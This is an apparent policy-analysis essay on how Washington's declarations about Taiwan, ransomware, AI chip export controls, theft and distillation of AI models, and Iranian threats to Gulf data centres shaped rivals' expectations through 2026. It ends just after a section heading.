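American policy on Taiwan has tried to avoid Acheson's problem by not drawing a line. In 1979 Washington recognised the government in Beijing and ended its alliance with Taipei. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act. Lissner and Rapp-Hooper's *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan* explains that the act requires the United States to supply the island with defensive weapons. The act does not oblige the United States to fight.

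President Biden departed from this ambiguity four times. In August 2021 he named Taiwan alongside the NATO allies, Japan and South Korea as places where the United States would respond to an attack, although it has no defence treaty with Taiwan. He answered "yes" when asked in October 2021 whether the United States would come to Taiwan's defence, and again in May 2022 when asked whether he would get involved militarily. In September 2022 he said that American forces would defend the island against "an unprecedented attack". Each time, officials said that US policy had not changed, and Biden said the same the day after his May statement.

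After the October statement, China's foreign ministry said that China had no room for compromise over Taiwan, and after the September one it lodged a formal protest. China's military response is harder to connect to Biden's words. Two days after his May statement, the Chinese military announced that it had held a patrol around Taiwan as a warning against "collusion" between Washington and Taipei. Its much larger live-fire drills that August followed a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Beijing therefore seems to have taken the visit more seriously than any of Biden's four statements. But it may have had the drills ready and been waiting for an occasion, in which case their size is weak evidence of how provoked it felt.

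A Chinese official could have read the statements and the corrections together without finding a contradiction. The decision to order American forces to fight would have been Biden's, so his answers were good evidence of what he personally intended. The corrections were better evidence that the next president would inherit no new commitment. They also made it easier for Biden to back down, because anyone accusing him of breaking his word would have had to explain away his own government's denials. In Fearon's terms, he had tied his hands loosely. Whatever credibility his statements had gained was mostly personal and ended when he left office in January 2025.

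The following month the State Department removed from its fact sheet on Taiwan a sentence saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The department called the change a routine update. Beijing took the omission as a loss of assurance, protested, and demanded that Washington correct what it called a mistake.

Since then, arms sales and the president's remarks have sent conflicting signals about US support for Taiwan. In December 2025 Trump authorised an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, the largest ever. WFTV's *Trump-Xi summit comes with high stakes for Taiwan* reports that by the following May he had not moved forward with delivery. China held large drills around the island at the end of December, though it was also in a dispute with Japan, whose prime minister had suggested that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Congress approved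 a further $14 billion package in January 2026, but the White House held it up. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Trump called this package a possible "negotiating chip" with Beijing. In a television interview he described Taiwan itself as a "very good bargaining chip".

Xi Jinping tested the ambiguity in Beijing in May 2026 by asking Trump whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump replied "I don't talk about that", by his own account in IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly*. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that policy was unchanged. After a second summit in September, the American ambassador to Beijing (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026) and Taiwan's deputy foreign minister (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after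 Trump-Xi summit*, 2026) said the same. Trump told reporters only that Xi "understands very much how I feel", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*.

Much of Beijing's effort has gone into getting Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, instead of its usual position that it "does not support" it. After the leaders' third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported the older wording, with Trump telling Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Taiwan's government had said hours earlier that the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and Beijing had every reason to publicise an American assurance.

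The legal scholar Jacques deLisle described the result as an "unstrategic ambiguity" in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). He advised against reading too much into developments that may not last. Strategic ambiguity is supposed to leave Beijing worried that America would fight. A president who treats Taiwan as something to trade reduces that worry, which makes an invasion more likely. But he also makes an invasion less likely by giving Beijing a reason to wait, because it might get by negotiation what it would otherwise have to fight for.

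Lissner and Rapp-Hooper are more worried about pressure short of war. They argue that Beijing will be tempted to pressure Taiwan if it thinks American commitment is fading, and that this would be a mistake, because American interests in Taiwan are growing and Washington would have to respond. If they are right, the danger is similar to the one people see in Acheson's speech, that a rival will act because the United States seems uninterested, and the United States will then turn out to care enough to respond.

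### Whether chips protect the island

One of those interests is AI hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the processors that the American company Nvidia designs for training and running AI models. A promise to defend Taiwan is therefore also a promise to defend the main source of the chips American AI developers depend on. Some people call the industry a "silicon shield" because they think it protects the island. They usually mean either that China will not attack because it needs the factories, or that America will fight because it needs them too.

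The argument about China is the weaker of the two. A war would probably wreck or idle the factories, so China would lose the chips it buys from them, which reduces what it would gain by invading (B). But American export rules already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. China would still lose many ordinary chips, but the United States would lose more in AI, and a Chinese leader who feared falling behind might count the American loss as a benefit.

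The argument about America is better supported. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found that people judge a country's resolve partly by its stakes, so dependence on Taiwanese chips should make an American threat more believable. But Trump has treated this dependence as a grievance, complaining that Taiwan "stole" the American chip business and should pay for protection. He has also used the threat of tariffs to push Taiwan into investing heavily in American chip plants. Each advanced factory that opens in the United States gives Washington slightly less reason to fight for the ones in Taiwan. His government's National Security Strategy of December 2025 mentioned chips as one reason for the focus on Taiwan, but gave more weight to the island's position between Northeast and Southeast Asia.

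Dependence can also make a government more reluctant to fight. The chips would stop coming during a war even if America won it, so a president who needed them badly might prefer a bad deal to a successful defence.

China's failure to invade is poor evidence for the shield. China had the same claim to the island in the decades before TSMC led the industry, and it did not invade then either. The difficulty of landing an army across the strait and the risk of war with a nuclear power could explain its restraint in both periods. Chinese military pressure has also grown during the years when AI made Taiwan's factories more valuable. That doesn't disprove the shield, since China's forces were growing too and the pressure might have been worse without it. But showing that the factories restrain Beijing requires evidence that Chinese leaders take them into account when they think about an attack.

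### Sixteen sectors and a grain cooperative

President Biden took the opposite approach with Russia. At a summit in June 2021, he gave President Putin a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that were "off-limits" to cyberattacks. Verdict notes that the list included food and agriculture. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's computers and demand payment to release them, had just caused fuel shortages on the American East Coast by attacking the company Colonial Pipeline. Putin denied that Russia was to blame for such attacks but agreed to talks on cybersecurity.

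In early July a Russian-speaking gang called REvil attacked Kaseya, an American software supplier, and through it up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin a week later and repeated the warning. REvil's websites went offline within days, and neither government explained why.

In September a newer gang called BlackMatter attacked New Cooperative, a grain cooperative with more than 50 sites in Iowa, and demanded $5.9 million. Cybersecurity Dive presented the attack as a test of Biden's red line. When the cooperative's negotiators pointed out that BlackMatter claimed to spare critical infrastructure, the gang replied, "You do not fall under the rules". It had published a list of targets it would not attack. According to the security company Rapid7 (2021), the list covered hospitals, power and water plants, the oil and gas industry, defence companies, nonprofits and government, but not food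 and agriculture.

BlackMatter also defended the attack to reporters, on the White House's terms as well as its own. In Insurance Journal's *Russia-Linked Ransomware Group Hits Iowa Grain Cooperative, Violating Biden Warning* (2021), the gang argued that the cooperative produced too little to count as critical and worked in only one state. It claimed to have spared dozens of "really critical" companies, such as those in oil and minerals. Biden had named sectors but had not said in public how large a company had to be before an attack on it crossed the line, and BlackMatter exploited that gap.

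BlackMatter may not have believed its own argument. It wanted $5.9 million and would have said almost anything to get it, and nobody can check how many oil companies it spared. If it did avoid them, Biden's list is not the best explanation, because the list also protected farms and the gang attacked one. Its members had probably learned to avoid oil companies from what happened to DarkSide, a gang to which BlackMatter appears to have had links. After DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, its infrastructure disappeared and the FBI recovered part of the $4.4 million ransom.

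Biden had also given the list to someone who was not carrying out the attacks. Putin would have had to make an effort to restrain the gangs, and he could always say that he had no control over them. In November 2021 BlackMatter announced that it was closing because of pressure from the authorities. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested several people it accused of belonging to REvil and said it had acted at Washington's request. The warnings might have contributed to the arrests, but Russia was massing troops on Ukraine's border at the time and may have wanted something to bargain with. It invaded the following month, and the cooperation ended.

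A list this long leaves out little, so it is unlikely to seem to permit attacks on what it omits. But its sixteen sectors cover a large part of the American economy, and nobody expects a president to confront Russia over every ransomware attack in them. An attacker can therefore start with the smallest company the list seems to cover and see whether the United States responds. If it doesn't, the attacker has some reason to doubt that it would defend the rest.

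### A posture for stolen and sabotaged AI

American AI developers own assets that foreign governments would like to steal or damage. The most valuable may be model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked people from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The item ranked most important was a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The ranking came from a workshop with 14 participants, so it summarizes informed opinion and is not evidence that such a strategy would work.

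Under the proposal, the government would first write a detailed and largely classified framework to guide its own agencies. From that it would derive a short public posture, "deliberately less specific", meant to influence what rivals expect. Stealing model weights, sabotaging infrastructure, attacking suppliers and coercing employees would lead to responses of different severity. Gekker and colleagues give economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as examples. They do not want Washington to publish a fixed table of offences and penalties, because officials will face cases that fit no category.

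They argue for declaring something because private companies own most frontier AI, and Washington has made no clear commitment about what it would do if another state attacked one of them. A rival may reasonably conclude that it would do little. If Washington then retaliates anyway, it runs all the risks of escalation without having had any chance to prevent the attack. They also think a commitment made before a major incident is more credible, leaves room for a measured response, and requires no new technology.

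They also warn that naming certain AI assets as strategic signals to rivals that these are worth attacking, and may suggest that their owner doubts it can protect them. This matters less for the best-known assets. Foreign intelligence services already know that the weights of a leading model are valuable, and Gekker and colleagues report that these services are targeting American AI. It matters more for an obscure supplier or a particular data centre, whose importance a rival might otherwise have missed. Iran's threats against American data centres in the Gulf show that such buildings can become targets in a conflict.

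Washington could name categories instead of particular buildings, but then it would face BlackMatter's argument. If the posture protects "frontier AI companies", a thief can claim that a start-up with a good model is not one of them. If it names the theft of weights, it may seem to tolerate the theft of training methods, which Gekker and colleagues say elsewhere might also have significant strategic value. A rival could conclude that distillation, training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities, is tolerated too. The posture could state that the list is incomplete, but Acheson's remark about the United Nations suggests that people may take little notice.

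A declaration can also do little to raise the chance of getting caught. Suppose Washington would detect half of all thefts of model weights, could prove who was responsible in 60% of those cases, and would respond in 80% of the cases it could prove. A thief would then face a 24% chance of punishment. A perfectly convincing declaration would raise the response rate to 100%, but the chance of punishment only to 30%. Raising the detection rate to 80% without a declaration would bring the chance of punishment to about 38%. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the US government usually identifies who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove in public.

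A public posture should therefore deter sabotage better than it deters theft. A wrecked data centre is hard to miss, while copying weights leaves the originals in place. But sabotage could also escape notice if the saboteur made a failed training run look like an ordinary fault.

A Chinese company that Washington has already cut off from advanced chips has less to lose from sanctions. It may also expect further restrictions whatever it does, so the gap between p and q is narrow before anyone issues a threat. Washington would also find it harder to defend a posture against sabotage as a principle if it adopted proposals to threaten sabotage against a rival's AI project.

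Before the proposal appeared, Washington had already made part of such a declaration by signalling that American AI was valuable. A national security memorandum of October 2024 called the protection of American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority", and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made keeping the American lead a central goal. According to Gekker and colleagues, neither document specified what would happen if a rival took one of these assets. Such statements risk advertising the assets' value while doing little to make rivals think punishment is more likely.

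Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a government has since adopted the classified part of the proposal. Publicly, Washington and Beijing agreed at the September 2026 summit on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, described it in an interview reported in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave few details, according to NPR's *The latest from Trump's press conference* (2026). An incident channel could help each government find out whether the other was behind an attack, or at least let the accused government deny it, but it does not commit either one to punishing theft.

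The proposal would also need officials to run it. Gekker and colleagues found that no office was in charge of extending American deterrence policy to AI, and they wanted the State Department, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the military and the intelligence agencies to agree on a policy. Trump had dismissed the White House's cybersecurity director, and the agency that protects government networks had been without a director for almost two years. A foreign government would probably notice the vacancy when deciding how seriously to take an American threat over stolen weights.

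## American statements about the chips and models China may have

A foreign government judging an American threat over stolen AI can look at Washington's record on AI chips. Since 2022 American officials have declared several times which chips China may have, and the limits have changed between administrations and sometimes within one. Chinese officials have usually replied in public, often within a day. China's later actions are harder to attribute to these declarations, because it had been trying to replace American chips for years.

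### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the most ambitious version of the policy at a technology conference on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, on a "sliding scale", but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also said that restrictions on Russia had left its military using chips from dishwashers, and he thought this showed that export controls could harm adversaries as well as keep technology from them. The policy was deliberate, and two weeks later another White House official, Tarun Chhabra, explained the same strategy in an interview at Brookings (2022), a Washington research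 institute.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and intended to refuse most applications. The rule also covered machines for making such chips and limited the help Americans could give Chinese factories making them. The department said it wanted to keep technology with military uses away from China's armed forces and security services. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described the approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence". In April 2023 he called the controls "tailored" and denied Beijing's charge that they were a "technology blockade".

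Chinese officials described the same rule as an attempt to hold the country back. The day after it came out, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies and preserve its technological hegemony. A foreign ministry paper of February 2023 listed export restrictions among the ways the United States suppressed other countries' technological development. The next month Xi Jinping told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

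Each reading had some support in Washington's words and actions. The list of restricted products was short, but the rule applied to civilian buyers in China as well as the army, and a policy of keeping the largest possible lead goes well beyond weapons. A Chinese official could conclude from Sullivan's public statements alone that he wanted China to stay behind.

Neither the speech nor the rule included any steps China could take to get the chips back. China would face the same controls whether it behaved well or badly, so p and q in the compliance inequality were equal, and the controls gave it no reason to hold back from anything. They were meant to slow China down, and would have done so equally well if Sullivan had never mentioned a maximum lead. He may have been addressing others, such as members of Congress or the governments of Japan and the Netherlands. Companies in those two countries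 make much of the chipmaking equipment, and both governments introduced their own controls in 2023.

China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It also spent heavily on its own chip industry, but it had set up a national investment fund for chips as early as 2014, and American sanctions on the Chinese company Huawei gave it another reason to seek self-reliance in 2019. The 2022 controls probably influenced Chinese companies more than the government, because the companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and now had a commercial reason to help develop alternatives.

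### The H20 in the spring and summer of 2025

Nvidia responded to the controls by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. By 2025 the main one was the H20. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said this had "effectively closed" the Chinese market, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2025). Nvidia said it could otherwise have sold $8 billion of H20s in one quarter.

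Huang met Trump in Washington in July. On the night of 14 July, Nvidia announced that it would soon resume sales, because the government had signalled that it would grant the licences.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the decision on CNBC the next day. "We don't sell them our best stuff", he said, nor the second or third best, and "fourth best is where we've come out" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He wanted to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In a longer quotation in Quartz, he said China was "more than capable" of building its own chips and the United States wanted to stay one step ahead so that the Chinese would keep buying. He also linked the sales to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The same day, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said America should take market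 share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

Lutnick and Sacks were probably speaking to American critics who thought the government was conceding too much to China. Those critics were not persuaded. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which monitors the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. To calm these critics, Lutnick had to make the chip sound poor and the deal sound like a trap, but Chinese officials could also hear what he said on CNBC.

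On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry tracking functions, and that American experts believed the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. On 10 August a social media account linked to Chinese state television said the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the chip, especially for government work.

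On 21 August the Financial Times linked this guidance to Lutnick's remarks. Its unnamed sources said that some senior Chinese leaders had found them "insulting", and that regulators had then looked for ways to discourage purchases. Nvidia later reported selling only about $50 million of H20s between August and October.

### Whether the insult caused the guidance

The newsletter ARPU used the Financial Times report to explain why Chinese regulators turned against the H20 within weeks of Beijing's fight to get it back. The wording also makes the story plausible, because a foreign official's boast about getting Chinese people addicted to something recalls the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, when Britain used force to keep the Chinese market open to its traders.

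Even if the sources described the leaders' feelings accurately, they may have been wrong about why the leaders acted. An official who blames Lutnick in a foreign newspaper may also be trying to warn Washington to choose its words more carefully. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can check the account.

The timing does not show whether Lutnick's remarks led Chinese regulators to discourage purchases of the H20, because he spoke one day after Nvidia announced the chip's return. From April to July, there were no legal H20 sales for regulators to discourage. Even if they had decided in May to push companies towards Chinese chips, the first visible sign would have come in late July.

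Chinese regulators also had a separate reason to worry about tracking, because members of Congress had introduced bills in May 2025 that would require advanced chips to reveal their location. The regulators may have used this as a pretext, but the Cyberspace Administration raised the issue publicly, while no Chinese official is on record blaming Lutnick. Even the summary of the Financial Times report by OODA Loop, a security news site, says that China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for several years and that the remarks intensified this effort.

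The April restriction alone could have justified the guidance. Suppose a Chinese company would gain 30 by building on American chips instead of Chinese ones if the supply continued, but would lose 100 if Washington cut it off halfway through. Buying American chips is then worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off is below about 23%. Washington had just stopped H20 sales with little warning and allowed them again three months later, so a company could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. Many Chinese companies still wanted the chip. They may have thought a cut-off was less likely, or expected the state to cover most of their losses.

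Lutnick's remark could also have influenced Beijing without offending anyone. He said openly that the sales were meant to keep China dependent. Even a calm government that believed him would have bought fewer chips, because it would have treated the offer as evidence of what Washington planned to do with that dependence later. The remark would then have backfired because it revealed the aim, and a more polite statement of the same aim would have done similar damage.

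Anger at Lutnick's remarks was probably not the main cause of the refusal, which was neither brief nor mostly about the H20. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. The policy carried on through the following year and covered much better chips, though the remarks may well have made Beijing's guidance earlier or harsher.

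The H20 episode is weaker evidence of provocation than it first appears. If the insult had been decisive, the episode would have been a real case of provocation in the strict sense, which the experiments did not show.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department turned this into a rule in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when they passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made Lutnick's argument more diplomatically, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology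 ecosystem".

Beijing also restricted the more capable H200, which suggests that Chinese leaders did not mainly resent being offered inferior goods. Eastland and Ford report from licensing data, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, that by May Washington had approved the sale of 272,000 AI processors to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. But on 14 July Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

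Some deliveries followed in August, when Beijing began letting in limited numbers of chips case by case. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, and Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed Washington's controls.

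Washington caused part of the earlier delay. Nvidia said that reviews and licensing had taken more than half a year. According to three unnamed sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his staff to go faster, which suggests that the slow process was not a deliberate attempt to withhold the chips. By the autumn, the main obstacle was on the Chinese side.

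Nvidia's sales figures raise doubts about the size of the stockpile. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation. Spread over the estimated 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Most of the chips may have arrived after the quarter ended or may not yet have been counted as sold, or the estimate may be too high. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these products to China.

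The US government has sent Chinese companies contradictory messages. Since January 2025, the Pentagon has listed Tencent among the companies it accuses of aiding China's military, yet the Commerce Department approved Tencent for 150,000 chips, more than half the total for the four companies. The Pentagon issued a list that added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew it, and included them again in June. A Chinese executive planning a data centre could not easily have predicted from these decisions how Washington would treat the company in two years.

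### Closing the route through foreign data centres

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Its new rule requires chip suppliers to have a licence to sell to data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a higher risk that chips would be diverted to China.

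Beijing replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and said it went against understandings between the two governments. The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

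Guo also complained that Washington had overstretched the concept of national security and abused export controls. Chinese spokespeople have said much the same about American chip rules since 2022, so these phrases reveal little about how angry Beijing is at a given time. The accusation of a broken understanding is more specific, and implies that Beijing thought it had received an assurance and may trust the next one less.

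Washington had reason to take the threat of countermeasures seriously. In October 2025 China had announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports ten days after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and both governments then suspended their measures. This time Washington persisted, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Xi received Trump in Shenzhen the same day. The meeting does not prove that Beijing was bluffing, because it could retaliate later, and the trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January.

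Beijing objected even though it was leaving 600,000 American chips in Hong Kong. It had let companies keep most of their allowance abroad, so it may have wanted Chinese chips in Chinese data centres while its developers went on using American ones elsewhere. The November rule threatened that arrangement. It also made dependence on American chips look riskier, which helps the officials in Beijing who want companies to buy Chinese ones.

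John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said the rule "sends a message to the CCP". But the government may have issued it that week for domestic reasons. Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, had just resigned over an affair with a businesswoman who, according to the New York Times, American authorities believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China rejects the report. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said this controversy had driven the rule. A Chinese analyst might therefore have been wrong to read the rule as a calculated signal before the summit.

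### Accusations over distillation

A developer short of chips can avoid some of the work of building a model by distilling an American one. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities. According to Just Security, Anthropic said it had traced over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to more than 24,000 fake accounts used by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A Chinese reader had some reason to be suspicious of the claim, because Anthropic competes with these companies, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter chip controls, and only Anthropic can see the accounts.

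The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. The memo came shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The US government planned to share information with American companies and help them defend themselves, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories.

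American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu, and on 23 July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened punishment, writing on X that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" when companies' covert, industrial-scale distillation became theft of intellectual property. Four days later, according to Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*, the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused American politicians of a double standard and promised to take all necessary measures if Washington harmed Chinese interests.

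Chinese officials were apparently more flexible in private. At Chengdu they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, according to an American official quoted in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They made no concrete commitments. One would expect this difference from their public replies if Beijing loses face by giving way in public (r), but the only account of that part of the conversation is American.

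On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the agency that protects government networks issued a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" since 2024, as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The advisory recommended defences to American companies and left any punishment to other parts of the government.

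The Chinese Commerce Ministry answered the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral method and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models themselves. It offered talks but warned that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies.

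By September each government had therefore drawn a red line, but neither was clear. Bessent's depended on where distillation becomes theft, and China's on what counts as suppression. Some Chinese developers had started asking their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins, according to a single source in Khaleej Times. Their questions show that the American complaints had got their attention, but not whether they wanted to stay within the line or to find out how much they could still do.

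The threat of sanctions was weaker against some of these companies than others. The Commerce Department had already put Z.AI on its blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025, so another listing could add little. When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the department still referred to sanctions only as a possibility, pointing to earlier statements that included Bessent's from July. The Chinese threat may have made Washington more cautious, but so might the two summits that autumn, or the difficulty of proving publicly who was behind a fraudulent account.

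There is better evidence that Chinese developers ran into practical obstacles. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to one of the unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A longer French version of the same Reuters report, Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, adds that Moonshot found it harder to get training data from Anthropic and OpenAI and began taking it from Google's and Meta's models instead. One would expect a company that still wanted the data to switch sources when it became harder to get, whereas a company that feared sanctions would have had reason to stop altogether.

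In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, about twelve times the February figure. The increase makes it hard to argue that the American warnings had stopped distillation. It does not show that they made it worse, because the two figures cover different companies and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the accounts. The government's statements may have had more effect on American companies, which received official advice and a promise of shared information, although those companies already had strong commercial reasons to defend their models.

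How much of the American lead Washington could protect this way depends on how heavily Chinese models rely on distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has said that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from its own changes to the architecture. The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot would have been a useful test, but the November chip rule came before anyone could see the result. Moonshot rents its computing power, mostly from foreign providers, and is now looking for more in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. If its next flagship is late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from a shortage of chips rather than from losing access to American models' answers.

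## Iran's threats against American data centres in the Gulf

The US government had worried that Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centres. In 2026 such data centres also became military targets. American cloud companies had expanded heavily in the Gulf, where land and energy are cheap, and in 2025 the United Arab Emirates and its American partners announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran hit American-owned data centres the next day and threatened Stargate UAE about a month later.

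### The strikes and the threats

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, these were the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure. Amazon confirmed the damage the next day. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps had trouble for more than 24 hours. Many companies had relied on one Amazon zone in the UAE to back up another. These backups failed because the drones hit two zones at once, according to Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*.

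On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 companies as targets, including Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and G42. They accused the companies of helping to plan and monitor American strikes, according to Capacity, a trade publication. The Guards threatened to attack the companies unless what they called assassinations stopped.

A strike hit Amazon's site in Bahrain one day later, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* quotes the Guards as saying on 2 April that they had "attacked and destroyed" the site because the assassinations had continued. They also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The city's media office called this fake news, then said a day later that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of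 Oracle's building.

Iran threatened the Stargate UAE data centre in a video on 3 April. Trump had been threatening to bomb Iran's power plants, and the Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari said that if he did, Iran would destroy Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology. He extended the threat to "all similar companies in the region that have American shareholders", according to the translation in w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The video then showed a satellite image of Stargate's construction site, with a caption saying that nothing stayed hidden from Iran's sight.

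Washington declared a ceasefire four days later. By then there had been no confirmed attack on the campus, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026).

### Why Iran chose data centres

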